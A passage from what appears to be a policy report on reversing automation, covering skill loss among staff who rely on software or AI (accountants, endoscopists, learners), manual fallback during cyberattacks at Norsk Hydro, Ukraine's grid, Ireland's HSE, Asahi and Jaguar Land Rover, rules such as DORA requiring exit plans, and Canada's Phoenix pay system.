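Losing the motive to learn may be worse than losing practice. An employer can make up for lost practice with exercises, but when AccComp offered training, people learned little from it because they expected the software to handle whatever they missed.

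*Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026), a theoretical paper, reaches a similar conclusion without assuming that anyone becomes complacent. It models an organisation that uses people and an automatic checker to find errors. The organisation's managers know that unused skill fades and choose how much practice to pay for. When the checker is better, a skilled person catches fewer extra errors while it is working, so each hour of practice is worth less and the managers pay for fewer hours.

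In Gan and Gan's numerical example, an organisation with a very good checker detects 99.3% of errors while the checker works, compared with 86.8% for one with a weaker checker. When the checker fails, the first organisation detects only 21.5% and the second 75.0%. The gap shrinks to 6 percentage points within ten periods because the first organisation starts retraining at once. Gan and Gan chose these numbers to illustrate the mechanism, and nobody has measured them in a real workplace. But if the model is right, warning managers about skill erosion will not always prevent it, because some will understand the risk and still decide that practice isn't worthwhile.

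The evidence from AccComp has limits. Nobody tested the accountants before, during or after the program's use, so the account relies on their memories. They also disliked the new system and wanted their automation back, so they had some reason to stress how hard the manual work was. The researchers based their loop on a standard template from management theory, and it may fit the case because they were looking for that pattern. But the unallocated differences are solid evidence that the team had lost track of a necessary step.

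### How the accountants recovered

The accountants learned a good deal from the program they had just lost. They copied its tax forms into spreadsheets and worked backwards to find its rules. They could still open old client files in it, so they compared its past results with their own calculations. They also read its manual and the tax law, and asked colleagues in other departments how to interpret the rules.

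AccComp held workshops on example cases and sent people to Chamber of Commerce courses, which were now compulsory. The team wrote its own manuals so that the knowledge would not disappear again. For the hardest cases, the firm paid consultants from the program's vendor. The consultants traced the missing differences and produced correct tax reports.

By mid-2017, about two years after the switch, the team's skills were clearly improving. One accountant who had mostly done general bookkeeping now spent most of her time on fixed assets. The team leader called the period "excruciating". AccComp then looked for ways to automate the repetitive parts of the work again.

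AccComp could recover largely because the vendor was still in business and still employed experts. Some of the expertise AccComp relied on was therefore outside the company, and AccComp had to pay for it. The program also followed fixed rules, which accountants could reconstruct from its output. Staff would have a much harder time doing this with a machine-learning system, because its results may not reduce to rules that a person can write down and follow.

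### Colonoscopies with and without AI

Medical records can sometimes show how much ability people lose, which interviews cannot. In a colonoscopy, a doctor looks for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. A standard measure of quality is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma.

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared how often doctors found adenomas in unaided colonoscopies before and after four Polish centres introduced an AI system that marks suspicious spots on the screen. After the introduction, the date of the examination determined whether the system was on, so doctors still did many examinations without it. The rate fell from 28.4% (226 of 795 examinations) in the three months before the introduction to 22.4%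 (145 of 648) in the three months after. Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

The study, published in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*, drew wide attention and several objections. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) lists the main ones. The patients differed between the two periods, the researchers had no data on how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel, and two secondary measures did not fall significantly. The average number of adenomas per examination fell from 0.54 to 0.43, narrowly missing statistical significance, and the number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, barely changed.

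Budzyń and colleagues answer part of this. The later group included more men, who tend to have more adenomas, so the rate should have risen. The drop also remained after the researchers adjusted for age and sex, and it appeared at all four centres.

Other figures in the paper are harder to reconcile with a general loss of skill. With the AI switched on, the doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations, still below their unaided rate before the AI was introduced. Either the system was of little help or something else had changed. Workload is one possible explanation, because the number of examinations nearly doubled after Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022 and the centres used the free capacity to take more patients from their waiting lists. The fall in the doctors' unaided rate was also uneven. The five women went from 37.5% to 22.4% and account for about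 two-thirds of the total drop, while the 14 men went from 25.2% to 22.4%, a change that could be due to chance.

The doctors had also kept practising. They did only about a fifth fewer unaided examinations in the second period than in the first, which is hardly enough to make a specialist with decades of experience forget how to spot an adenoma. If the AI caused the drop in detection, it probably changed how carefully they looked. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that doctors who are used to the system may become less motivated and less focused without it.

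A Norwegian trial came closer to testing a reversal by removing the AI altogether. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after AI use. They counted examinations in which the doctor found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more, a somewhat cruder measure.

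| | Poland, experienced | Norway, experienced | Norway, less experienced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 28.4% | 28.3% | 31.9% |
| With AI | 25.3% | 26.7% | 39.5% |
| Without AI, later | 22.4%, with AI still in use on other days | 27.2%, after removal | 36.3%, after removal |

Neither Norwegian group got significantly worse. For the experienced doctors, the odds of finding a polyp were 7% lower after the AI than before it, with a margin of error from 24% lower to 12% higher. That rules out a fall as large as the Polish estimate of 31%, though not a smaller one. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish effect may disappear once doctors stop using AI.

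This null result also has weaknesses. The AI did not help the experienced doctors find more polyps, so they may have paid it little attention and never come to rely on it. Three of the seven less experienced doctors did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase. The less experienced doctors were also gaining experience throughout the study, which could hide a loss of skill.

Other findings are broadly consistent with the Norwegian study. Pedersen and colleagues cite a three-year observational study in which unaided detection did not decline after AI was introduced. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) compared only six doctors, but found that those who had trained with AI did better in later colonoscopies. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of clinical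 deskilling only in the Polish study.

The evidence that a few months of AI use permanently damages an experienced doctor's skill is weak. None of these studies provides much information about a doctor who has not done an unaided examination for seven years.

### People who are still learning

The evidence is stronger for beginners, because researchers can assign them at random to work with or without AI. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) had programmers learn Trio, a Python code library that none of them knew. According to InfoQ (2026), the 52 participants were mostly junior, and those who could use an AI assistant scored 17% lower on a quiz afterwards. The newsletter Engineer's Codex reported that they were not significantly faster either, with a median time of about 19.5 minutes against 23 for those without AI.

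The gap between the groups with and without AI was widest on debugging questions. This is a bad sign for oversight, since people who check or take over a machine's work need to find its mistakes. The group without AI ran into more errors while coding, and The Decoder's *AI coding tools hurt learning unless you ask why, Anthropic study finds* suggests this helped them understand the library.

How participants used the assistant seems to have made a large difference to their quiz scores. Those who asked it about concepts scored 65% or higher, compared with below 40% for those who had it write the code. But participants chose their own approach, so those who asked about concepts may already have been more curious or more able. The quiz also came straight after the tasks, so it did not measure what they would know after a month on a real project.

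Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, ran larger trials, with 1,222 people in all. In the first, people worked on 12 fraction problems with or without GPT-5, and then everyone tried three more without AI. The group that had used AI solved 57% of these, and the control group solved 74%. The comparison was not quite fair, because the researchers had excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, and people who were bad at fractions could avoid exclusion by asking the AI. The researchers kept 97% of the AI group but only 74% of the control group.

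They fixed this in a second trial by testing people before the AI was available. The gap shrank from 17 points to 6, with AI users solving 71% of the final problems and the control group 77%, but it was still measurable after a session of about 15 minutes. It was concentrated among the 61% of AI users who said they had mainly asked for answers. They solved 65% of the problems, while those who asked for hints solved 76%, about the same as the control group.

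Some of the effect may come from lower effort rather than lost ability. The AI disappeared without warning and nobody earned more for a correct answer, so people who had just lost a convenient tool might not have bothered to try. In the first trial, they skipped more problems than the control group did. An accountant or doctor whose job depends on the result would presumably try harder.

Studies of school pupils and puzzle-solvers have found broadly similar results. *The enrichment paradox* (2026) cites an experiment in which students who practised with GPT-4 scored 17% lower in an unaided exam after four 90-minute sessions. A version that gave hints instead of answers removed the harm, though Liu and colleagues describe the same result as only a partial improvement. In a logic-puzzle experiment, *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people used AI more when it was cheaper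 to ask, and those who asked did worse after it was taken away.

Records from outside the laboratory cover much longer periods. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a competitive programming website, from 2018 to 2025. Users whose practice showed stronger signs of AI use improved more slowly on average. This pattern did not appear among users on the rosters of elite competitions, which ban AI. Those competitions may select people who use AI to learn more. Alternatively, people may practise differently when they know they will face a test without AI. If the second explanation is right, employers could protect skills fairly cheaply by holding regular unaided tests, which AccComp never held.

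### How long unused skills last

People lose mental skills and skills that require accuracy faster than physical ones, according to research reviewed by Gan and Gan. Airline pilots who rely on automation, for example, keep their hand-flying technique better than the thinking that goes with it, such as working out where the aircraft is and what to do next. In a test of 126 randomly chosen airline pilots, recent flying practice was a better predictor than total flight experience of how well they could fly a precise approach by hand.

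Much office work relies on skills that are closer to the pilots' thinking than to their technique, so those skills may fade relatively quickly. An accountant with 15 years of experience who has not done the work recently could therefore be less ready to take over than a colleague with three years of experience who did it last month.

The data do not support a single rate of skill loss. *The enrichment paradox* fits a forgetting rate to results from each of four fields, and the fastest rate is about 25 times the slowest. The four sets of results include the disputed Polish study and the GPT-4 experiment, in which the students probably never learned the material.

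There is even less evidence on how fast skills come back. The Norwegian doctors, who had used AI for months while the rest of their job stayed the same, showed no significant deficit after the AI was gone. AccComp's accountants were still improving after two years, but they had to relearn complicated rules, and some were learning them for the first time.

### Where new experts come from

Even if skills never faded, people would still retire or change jobs. Suppose an organisation has 100 experts in a task it has automated, 10% of those remaining leave each year, and it replaces none of them. After one year it has 90, after two 81, and after seven:

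100 × 0.9⁷ ≈ 48

If it replaces half of those who leave, it still has about 70. Output need not fall in either case while the system works, so managers may not notice.

Restarting recruitment does not help straight away. If the organisation begins hiring in year seven and recruits take four years to become experts, the number of experts keeps falling until year eleven, when about 31 of the original 100 remain. The remaining experts also have to teach the recruits while doing their own work. A promise to retrain people when necessary is therefore no substitute for having trained staff. Gan and Gan calculate that if training takes four periods to take effect and an organisation loses 10% of its capability in each, it needs to start with 37% more capability than its minimum to avoid falling below it.

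These figures assume that employers stop training new experts, and AI may give them a reason to stop. *Deskilling and upskilling with AI systems* (Crowston and Bolici, 2025) reviews studies in which AI helped beginners much more than experienced workers. In one, customer service agents with an AI assistant solved 14% more problems per hour on average. The newest and least skilled agents solved 34% more, while the best gained little. Crowston and Bolici call this deskilling because the job now requires less skill, though the agents did not necessarily become worse at it. Employers have less reason to provide years of training if beginners using AI perform almost as well as veterans.

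The employer may also decide that it needs fewer beginners. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), by Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, used US payroll records to show that employment of 22-to-25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 13% relative to less exposed occupations since generative AI became widespread. Employment of older workers in the most exposed occupations held steady or grew. Interest rates rose and technology companies cut back after a hiring boom in the same period, so AI may explain only part of the decline. In October 2025, the Budget Lab at Yale University found no discernible disruption in the US labour market as a whole, but an economy-wide measure could easily miss a change among beginners in a few occupations.

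Beginners who do find a place may be trained differently. *Mentorship, Interrupted* (2026) argues that generative AI is disrupting Google Summer of Code, which pairs newcomers to open-source software with experienced mentors, and that mentors now matter more.

Job and usage statistics can't show whether the beginners are learning. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) points out that data on AI adoption mostly record how people use skills they already have. Experiments can measure learning, but only in small groups and over short periods. The paper acknowledges that nobody has proved that AI is eroding learning on a large scale. A shortage might also take years to appear, because many experts who learned their work before these tools existed are still in their jobs. Ford could hire its veterans partly because other companies had spent decades training them.

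## Emergency returns to manual work, and the plans behind them

Cyberattacks sometimes force organisations to return to manual work, usually without notice. This is not an automation reversal, because the organisation wants its system back as soon as possible, but it does test whether staff have retained their expertise and whether the manual fallback works. In five well-known cases, output ranged from nearly normal to none.

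| Case | Manual work began | What kept going | Time to recover | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ukrainian power grid, 2015 | Within hours | Power returned within about six hours | Almost a year without automation | No total found |
| Norsk Hydro, 2019 | Same day | Most business areas near normal, one at about half | Weeks to months | About NOK 800 million |
| Irish health service, 2021 | Same day | Many services, but slower; some closed | Just over four months | €51 million in 2021, excluding much staff time |
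| Asahi, 2025 | Within days | Brewing soon restarted, with limited deliveries | About two months for electronic orders | October sales down about 10% for beer and 40% for soft drinks |
| Jaguar Land Rover, 2025 | No manual production | No cars for about five weeks | About 11 weeks | £196 million in direct costs, plus lost sales |

### Norsk Hydro: a ring binder and missing buttons

Norsk Hydro is a Norwegian aluminium company that had about 170 plants in 2019. On 19 March that year, attackers hit it with ransomware, software that encrypts files so that criminals can demand money to unlock them. Hydro shut down its network and refused to pay. The whole workforce used pen and paper in the first days, according to *Hackers hit Norsk Hydro with ransomware. The company responded with transparency* (Briggs, 2019). Briggs wrote the article for Microsoft, which helped with the recovery.

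Output held up surprisingly well. Hydro's *Update on cyber attacks March 21* reported that energy and alumina production were normal after two days, and that its metal plants were running with more manual work than usual. The worst-hit business, Extruded Solutions, which shapes aluminium into parts, was at about 50% of capacity and was using stock to keep up deliveries. Six days later it had reached 70–80%, although its Building Systems unit had only just restarted and was at 20% (Hydro's *Update on cyber attack March 27*). Building Systems was at 40–50% the next day (Hydro's *Update on cyber attack March 28*).

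These figures overstate what manual work could do, because much of the machinery stayed automated. Two Hydro executives explain in the Norwegian Ocean Industry Authority's *Ransomware taught key lessons* that production was not directly connected to the company's IT platform, so most factories could keep running for a while. But they had lost their customer lists and order books, and staff searched wastepaper baskets for printouts that might show what to make and for whom.

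One plant, in Lichtervelde, Belgium, hardly suffered, because its sales manager distrusted the IT system and printed all the orders every Monday to keep in a ring binder. This manual fallback cost very little, but it was one man's habit, so it protected only his plant.

Some factories did need people to run machines by hand, and that was harder. Halvor Molland, Hydro's head of communications, said of some machines that "nobody in the workforce had experience of running them manually". Retired employees came back to help. Briggs describes them as familiar with the old paper system, so they may have helped with orders as well as machines. Molland would not go as far as the headlines crediting pensioners with saving Hydro, and neither account includes how many returned or how much they produced. They are a clear example of expertise retained outside the organisation, but a company can't count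 on it for long, because each year fewer people remain who worked there before the machines were automated.

To fall back on manual work, a factory needs machines with manual controls as well as workers who know how to run them. Molland said that Hydro had removed "a few too many buttons" in the name of efficiency and that putting some back made sense.

Molland said that most of the group worked for six to eight weeks as if it had thrown out its computers and phones. Hydro put the total cost at around NOK 800 million. Four of its five business areas stayed near normal by using workarounds that the company described as "work-intensive".

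### Ukraine: controls nobody had taken out

On 23 December 2015, attackers took over the control systems of three regional electricity companies in Ukraine and cut power to about 225,000 customers. They also disabled equipment the companies needed to restore power remotely, according to CISA's *Cyber-Attack Against Ukrainian Critical Infrastructure*, an alert from the US government's cybersecurity agency based on interviews with the companies' staff.

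After the cyberattack on Ukraine's power grid, crews drove to the substations and closed the circuit breakers by hand. They could do this because the substations still had manual controls from the Soviet era, E&E News reported, and power was back within six hours. At one company the interruption lasted three hours, according to *Analysis of the Cyber Attack on the Ukrainian Power Grid* (2016), a joint study by the North American electricity industry's information-sharing centre (E-ISAC) and the cybersecurity training institute SANS.

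Lee and Conway, who helped write that study, later gave most of the credit to operators who still knew how to run the grid manually, in *Ten Years After Ukraine's Power Grid Cyberattack*. These operators had reason to keep using their manual skills because they already had to cope when lightning or a fault knocked out equipment. Hydro's machine operators apparently had no such reason.

The companies went without automation for almost a year, not only for those six hours. Customers had electricity, but the grid was harder to run, and CISA found that all three companies were still operating under constraints after they had restored power. The emergency was also small by the standards of a national grid. E-ISAC and SANS rated its effect on Ukraine's power system as low because it reached a small share of customers for a few hours.

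Larger and more automated utilities might find the same response much harder. Marty Edwards, who led the US government's response team for industrial control systems, told E&E News that manual control is easier when staff are in one small region than when they are scattered across several states. Ukraine's crews also benefited because their companies had left the old controls in place when they automated the substations, though nobody had designed this as a safeguard.

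Some American politicians wanted to create that advantage deliberately. *Risch, King Reintroduce Bill to Protect Energy Infrastructure from Cyberattacks* (Office of Senator Jim Risch, 2019) describes a bill, inspired partly by Ukraine, to study whether analogue devices and manual procedures could replace some automated controls. Fairley's *Unplugging From Digital Controls to Safeguard Power Grids* reported that both houses of Congress passed versions of it. The bill provided for research and a working group but did not require utilities to install any manual switches.

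There is a case against expanding manual backups. Cris Thomas, a security strategist quoted by E&E News, called manual backups at the expense of cyberdefence "a step backward", and better software security may well prevent more outages per dollar. A utility would also have to pay crews to practise work it hopes they will never need. But security spending protects only against attackers, while a manual fallback also helps if the owner decides that the system must be removed.

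### Ireland: paper worked, up to a point

Early on 14 May 2021, ransomware hit Ireland's Health Service Executive (HSE), which runs the country's public health services. The HSE switched off all its IT systems to stop the attack from spreading. Doctors and nurses lost access to patient records and laboratory systems, and many went back to pen and paper that day. Email and networked phones were down too, so staff used mobile phones, fax machines and face-to-face meetings, according to PwC's *Conti cyber attack on the HSE* (2021), a review the HSE's board commissioned.

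How well a service kept running depended on what it had used computers for. *Financial impact of cyber security attack* (2022), a report by Ireland's Comptroller and Auditor General, gives several examples. Laboratories still did blood tests, but some took longer. Hospitals could still take X-rays, but doctors could not see a patient's earlier images or send new ones to another hospital. Radiotherapy stopped at five centres. It cannot be done manually, so the only fallback was working machines elsewhere, and the HSE arranged for private hospitals to treat urgent patients. The technology publication The Stack reported that 31 of the 54 acute hospitals cancelled some services.

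Paper records were also worse. The computers had prompted staff for required information, and without those prompts staff may not have recorded some of it. Staff later had to enter the paper records into the restored systems, and the HSE said it could not retrieve some data.

PwC said the units "arguably best-equipped" for a long outage were those that still relied on paper records. It called this a positive feature during the attack, but also a sign of how much modernisation the health service needed. Both judgements seem right, because a hospital that has never automated its records can keep using them through an outage but has the disadvantages of paper the rest of the time.

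The HSE had no list showing which clinical systems to restore first, so its technical teams could not concentrate on the most urgent ones. It was very lucky that the criminals posted a link to a key that unlocked the files six days after the attack. Even with the key, the HSE had restored only about half of its applications by mid-June, and 1,075 of 1,087 by 21 September, 130 days after the attack. PwC thought recovery from backups would probably have taken considerably longer. Staff might then have had to work on paper into the winter.

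The HSE spent €37 million on running costs and €14 million on capital in 2021 because of the attack. These figures are a poor measure of what manual work cost. The HSE could not tell the auditor how much it had spent on keeping paper records or typing them up afterwards, and nobody estimated the cost of the cancelled appointments, partly because the pandemic was also causing cancellations.

### Asahi and Jaguar Land Rover: the same problem, two outcomes

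Two attacks in the autumn of 2025 hit companies that make physical products, and only one of them could keep selling by hand.

Asahi, Japan's largest brewer, announced on 29 September 2025 that a cyberattack had stopped its ordering and shipping in Japan. The main problem was processing and delivering orders rather than brewing. Staff began taking orders by phone and fax and writing them down, and the company's six Japanese breweries restarted on 2 October. Asahi gave priority to a few products, above all its Super Dry beer, while many others ran short.

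Asahi reported that its October revenue in Japan was roughly 10% lower than a year earlier for beer and about 40% lower for soft drinks. It resumed electronic ordering in early December and expected deliveries to return to normal by February 2026. Paper orders thus preserved a large part of the business for about two months. This was possible partly because fax machines are still common in Japanese shops and offices, so many customers could send an order on paper. If those customers had got rid of their fax machines, Asahi would have had more trouble, however well it had trained its own staff.

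Jaguar Land Rover (JLR), the British carmaker, shut down its systems after a cyberattack at the end of August 2025 and built no cars until a phased restart began on 8 October. Output was back to normal by mid-November. JLR reported £196 million in direct costs for the quarter to September, not counting lost sales. The Cyber Monitoring Centre, a British non-profit that rates the severity of cyberattacks, estimated that the attack cost the UK economy £1.9 billion and affected more than 5,000 organisations, including suppliers and dealers.

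JLR still had its skilled workers, who were at home on full pay, but it couldn't coordinate production. A modern car plant builds vehicles to many different specifications, and suppliers deliver parts in the order the line will need them. Without the computers, workers may know how to fit a seat but not which seat goes in which car, or whether it has arrived. That is probably why JLR didn't attempt manual production. By contrast, a clerk can handle orders for Super Dry by fax because every customer gets the same crate.

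JLR shows clearly that retained expertise isn't enough, even when every employee is still on the payroll.

### What an emergency can and cannot show

These cases are good evidence about whether people can run a process at all. Ukraine's crews could restore power by hand, Irish radiotherapists could not treat patients without their systems, and some of Hydro's machine operators needed help from pensioners. Interviews or surveys would hardly have settled this, since managers at all these organisations might sincerely have said their staff could cope.

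The cases are poor evidence about whether people could do the work permanently. Staff will work overtime for a few weeks, customers will forgive late deliveries, and managers can postpone anything that isn't urgent. A rough calculation shows how quickly postponed work adds up. Let *c* be the share of normal volume that staff can handle by hand, *T* the length of the outage in days, and *s* the spare capacity after the system returns, as a share of normal volume. The backlog, measured in days of normal work, and the time needed to clear it are:

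backlog = (1 − *c*) × *T*

time to clear it = (1 − *c*) × *T* / *s*

Suppose a laboratory can process 60% of its usual tests by hand during a 30-day outage. It falls 12 days behind, and with 10% spare capacity afterwards it needs another 120 days to catch up. Some postponed work disappears because a customer buys a different beer or a patient goes elsewhere, but that is a loss too. If the laboratory gave up the system for good, the backlog would keep growing unless it accepted fewer tests or hired about two-thirds more staff (1 / 0.6 ≈ 1.67), assuming that output rises in proportion to staff.

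None of the accounts gives a reliable value for *c*. Hydro's 50% for Extruded Solutions comes closest, but it includes machines that were still automated and plants that had not restarted. Reports of outages usually give money lost and days until recovery, and neither is enough to work out how many people the job would take by hand.

In some ways, though, an emergency is harder than a planned reversal. The organisation loses its email, records and automation at once, on a day the attacker chooses. An agency that decides to stop using a benefits algorithm can keep its database and phones, train people first and switch over one office at a time. JLR's five weeks without making cars show how little people may be able to do when they lose all the systems that support their work, including ones nobody wanted to give up. A carmaker might still be able to take back a single automated task, such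 as inspecting paint.

The kind of work that went back to people also mattered, since most of it was keeping records, passing on orders and operating switches. In the Irish hospitals, people had been making the medical decisions all along. Paper would have helped much less if a machine had been deciding which patients to treat first.

These cases may make manual fallback look worse than it usually is, because outages make the news when they cause disruption. A company whose staff switched to printed instructions and lost half a day's work might never appear in a list like this. The abandoned algorithms discussed earlier have the opposite bias.

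### Plans, drills and what they missed

Hydro had emergency plans at corporate, business-area and plant level, and it had practised for a cyberattack. Molland believed this preparation helped, though he admitted that nobody had imagined an attack of this scale. The HSE had experience of crises, above all the pandemic, but according to The Stack's account of the PwC review, it had no documented plans for recovering from a wide-scale ransomware attack, except for one core system.

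Hydro's drills may explain why it did better, but a metal factory whose machines run separately from the office network is also easier to keep running than a hospital. Neither account mentions a plan that included Hydro's two most effective fallbacks, the ring binder and the pensioners.

A written plan can also exist for years without anybody knowing whether it works. In January 2016, two US bodies that oversee the power grid reviewed nine utilities' plans for recovering from a widespread blackout. E&E News reported that all nine had detailed plans, but the reviewers still wrote 102 pages on how to strengthen them, including by checking that the recovery strategies would work in practice. In Ireland, internal auditors warned in 2019 that the HSE had no standard approach to backup and recovery and hadn't finished its national policy. Managers accepted the auditors' recommendations, and the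 attack came two years later. The HSE's board then accepted the PwC review, which made 83 key recommendations. By June 2022, seven months later, the HSE had fully implemented three of them, according to the Comptroller and Auditor General, though many of the others were bound to take years.

CISA advises operators to practice their contingency plans as well as write them, and to assume that the control system may be working against them. A useful drill for automation reversal would be narrower. A manager would switch off one system for a day, keep everything else running, and count how many cases the ordinary staff completed and how many they got wrong. Repeating this once or twice a year would measure *c* and show whether it was falling. It would also help staff keep their skills. But each drill would reduce output for a day and risk some errors, and the manager who approved it may have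 moved on long before it proves useful.

### Rules that require a way back

Some laws and government policies already require organisations to plan how they would operate without a given system. Three of the most relevant cover European finance, the Canadian government and US federal agencies, and they deal with quite different problems.

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied to banks, insurers and other financial firms since January 2025. Article 28 requires a firm to have an exit strategy for any outside technology service that supports a critical or important function. The firm must be able to leave the provider without disrupting its business, breaching its regulatory duties or harming its service to clients. Its exit plans must be documented, "sufficiently tested" and periodically reviewed. They must set out how the firm would move the service and its data to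 another provider or back in-house. Article 11 also requires firms to test their technology continuity plans at least once a year.

That is stricter than anything Hydro or the HSE appears to have faced, but DORA addresses a firm's dependence on its suppliers rather than its dependence on automation. Bringing a service "in-house" can simply mean running it on the firm's own servers. A bank can also exit fully by moving its credit scoring from one company's model to another's, without a loan officer making any decisions. In this report's terms, DORA requires firms to be ready for replacement. A model that the bank built and runs itself may not need an exit strategy under Article 28.

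Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making sorts federal systems into four levels according to how much their decisions affect people and how easily those effects can be reversed. The effects range from slight and brief at level I to very serious and permanent at level IV. At levels III and IV, the department using the system must have continuity plans in case it becomes unavailable. A second computer system could meet that requirement, but a human must also make the final decision at these levels, so someone in the department should still have practice making such decisions.

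At levels I and II, the system may decide without direct human involvement, and the directive does not require a continuity plan. This makes sense for protecting the people affected by each decision, but not for keeping automation reversible, because a plan is most needed where a system has fully taken over from people. A department could run dozens of low-impact systems, each harmless on its own, and end up with nobody who remembers how to do the work.

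In the United States, federal agencies must stop any use of "high-impact" AI that does not comply with a set of minimum practices. The rule comes from Memorandum M-25-21, which the White House's Office of Management and Budget issued in April 2025. It defines high-impact AI as AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on people's rights or safety. Agencies had a year to put the practices in place, which include testing before use, monitoring, staff training, human oversight and a way to appeal.

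Of the three, only the memorandum can directly require that a working AI system be taken out of service. However, an agency's chief AI officer can waive a minimum practice by finding in writing that it would increase overall risk or create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". That would be hard to argue if the agency still had trained staff, but an agency that had let them all go could argue it honestly. The waiver is sensible in any single case, since nobody gains if benefits stop going out, but it lets an agency weaken the duty to stop by neglecting its own fallback. Like the EU's AI Act, the memorandum requires human oversight but doesn't require enough people to do the work.

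No public audit seems to have checked whether organisations under any of these three rules could hand the work back to people. The tests DORA requires should produce records that supervisors can inspect, but those records are mostly confidential, and they will show whether a bank can change supplier rather than whether its staff could take over the work.

There is better evidence for less ambitious rules, such as the requirement in Norway's emergency preparedness regulations that hydropower companies keep their control systems separate from the rest of their IT. Hydro's hydropower plants followed this rule and escaped the 2019 attack, while its factories, which had no such obligation, did not. The rule prevented an outage but did nothing to preserve manual skills, so it isn't in itself a model for reversing automation. However, an inspector can check compliance by seeing whether the two networks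 are connected. An equally checkable rule for manual fallback might require an office to process a set number of cases by hand each quarter and report the results.

### A checklist for switching AI off

*AI Debris* (Frimpong, 2026) proposes a 13-step checklist for withdrawing an AI system. Frimpong uses "debris" to mean what the system leaves behind, such as distorted records, routines that still assume its output, and staff who have lost their judgement. The organisation first sets out what triggers a withdrawal and preserves a record of the system's past decisions. It then reviews incidents, looks for contaminated data and leftover routines, gives people a way to challenge old decisions, names an officer responsible for the remaining problems, repairs what it can and records the lessons.

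In step 6, on retained expertise, the organisation has to ask whether staff could competently do the original task today without the system, and support its answer with evidence such as interviews, training gaps and a table of who can do what. AccComp, the Finnish accounting firm, failed to ask this before it dropped its software.

The checklist is a proposal, and no organisation in the paper has used it. Frimpong illustrates the problem with Amazon's abandoned hiring tool and the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, but he concedes that there is no documented evidence of how the hiring tool affected Amazon's recruiters afterwards. He also doubts that many organisations would adopt the checklist voluntarily, because they would have to record their own failures and name someone responsible. He thinks it would need backing from regulators or large customers, and some legal protection for those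 who report honestly.

Step 6 also comes late, after the organisation has decided to withdraw the system. If the answer is bad, the organisation has the same choice as Arkansas did in 2018, either to stop and let the applications pile up or to find a reason to carry on. It would be more useful to ask the question during the annual budget, while there is still time to train someone.

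## Systems that stayed in use after scandal: exit costs and dependence

An organisation can know that a system is failing and still keep it for years. Canada's federal government has used the Phoenix system to pay its staff since 2016, although Phoenix has never paid them reliably. The UK Post Office still runs its branches on Horizon, whose errors contributed to the convictions of hundreds of innocent people. Both became national scandals, but neither organisation went back to its old way of working.

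Phoenix replaced a 40-year-old computer system that left far more of the work to pay advisers. Going back to that system would still have been a reversal of automation, because it would have returned that work to people.

### Phoenix: the pay advisers left first

In 2009 the Canadian government began to modernise how it paid 290,000 employees in 101 departments and agencies. It planned to move the pay work of 46 of these organisations to a Pay Centre in Miramichi, New Brunswick, and to introduce new software in all 101. According to the Auditor General of Canada's *Building and Implementing the Phoenix Pay System* (2018), the government expected to save about C$70 million a year, largely by eliminating about 1,200 pay adviser positions. The Pay Centre would have 550 positions, 460 of them for advisers.

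The Pay Centre finished hiring advisers in January 2015, more than a year before Phoenix went live. Many experienced advisers had not moved to New Brunswick, so many of the new advisers were learning the job. An adviser had previously handled 184 employees' files on average. Public Services and Procurement Canada, the department in charge, expected each adviser to handle 200 at the Pay Centre and then 400 with Phoenix. By July 2015 it knew that they were handling only about 150.

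If each adviser handled 400 files, 460 advisers could just cover the 184,000 employees of the 46 departments. At 150 files each, the work would take about 1,230 advisers, roughly the number of positions the government had eliminated. The staffing plan therefore worked only if Phoenix more than doubled each adviser's output, and nobody had yet run Phoenix in a real department.

The software was not ready. In 2012 the contractor, IBM, had priced the work at C$274 million, but the approved budget was C$155 million. The executives running the project cut the work to fit the budget, removing or postponing more than 100 functions, including the processing of retroactive pay. In June 2015 they cancelled a pilot in one department because the software had major defects and rescheduling the pilot would have delayed the launch.

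On 11 February 2016 the consulting firm Gartner recommended starting with a few departments with simple pay and running the old system in parallel in case Phoenix failed. The executives launched Phoenix 13 days later without considering the advice. They had a contingency plan, but nobody had tested it, and in all but one of its scenarios Phoenix would keep running while staff dealt with the problem.

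About 30% of employees had an error in the pay issued on 6 April 2016, and about 51% did a year later. By June 2017 there were more than 494,500 outstanding pay requests, and underpayments and overpayments totalled over C$520 million. The Auditor General of Canada called the project "an incomprehensible failure of project management and oversight".

That audit ended at the launch, so it does not explain why the government didn't bring back the old system, but some of the obstacles are clear. The old pay system had no data link to the departments' human resources (HR) systems, so pay advisers worked alongside HR staff instead, according to the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat, which manages the public service. Phoenix takes its data directly from the HR systems. To go back, the government would have had to rehire advisers across 46 departments, rebuild their working arrangements with HR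 and load everyone's pay records, many of them wrong, into the old system.

### Paying for the software and for the people

The Secretariat estimated in 2018 that Phoenix's unplanned costs would be about C$336 million a year, nearly five times the savings the government had hoped for. It thought the system could take about five years to stabilise, but the department in charge expected it to take less time.

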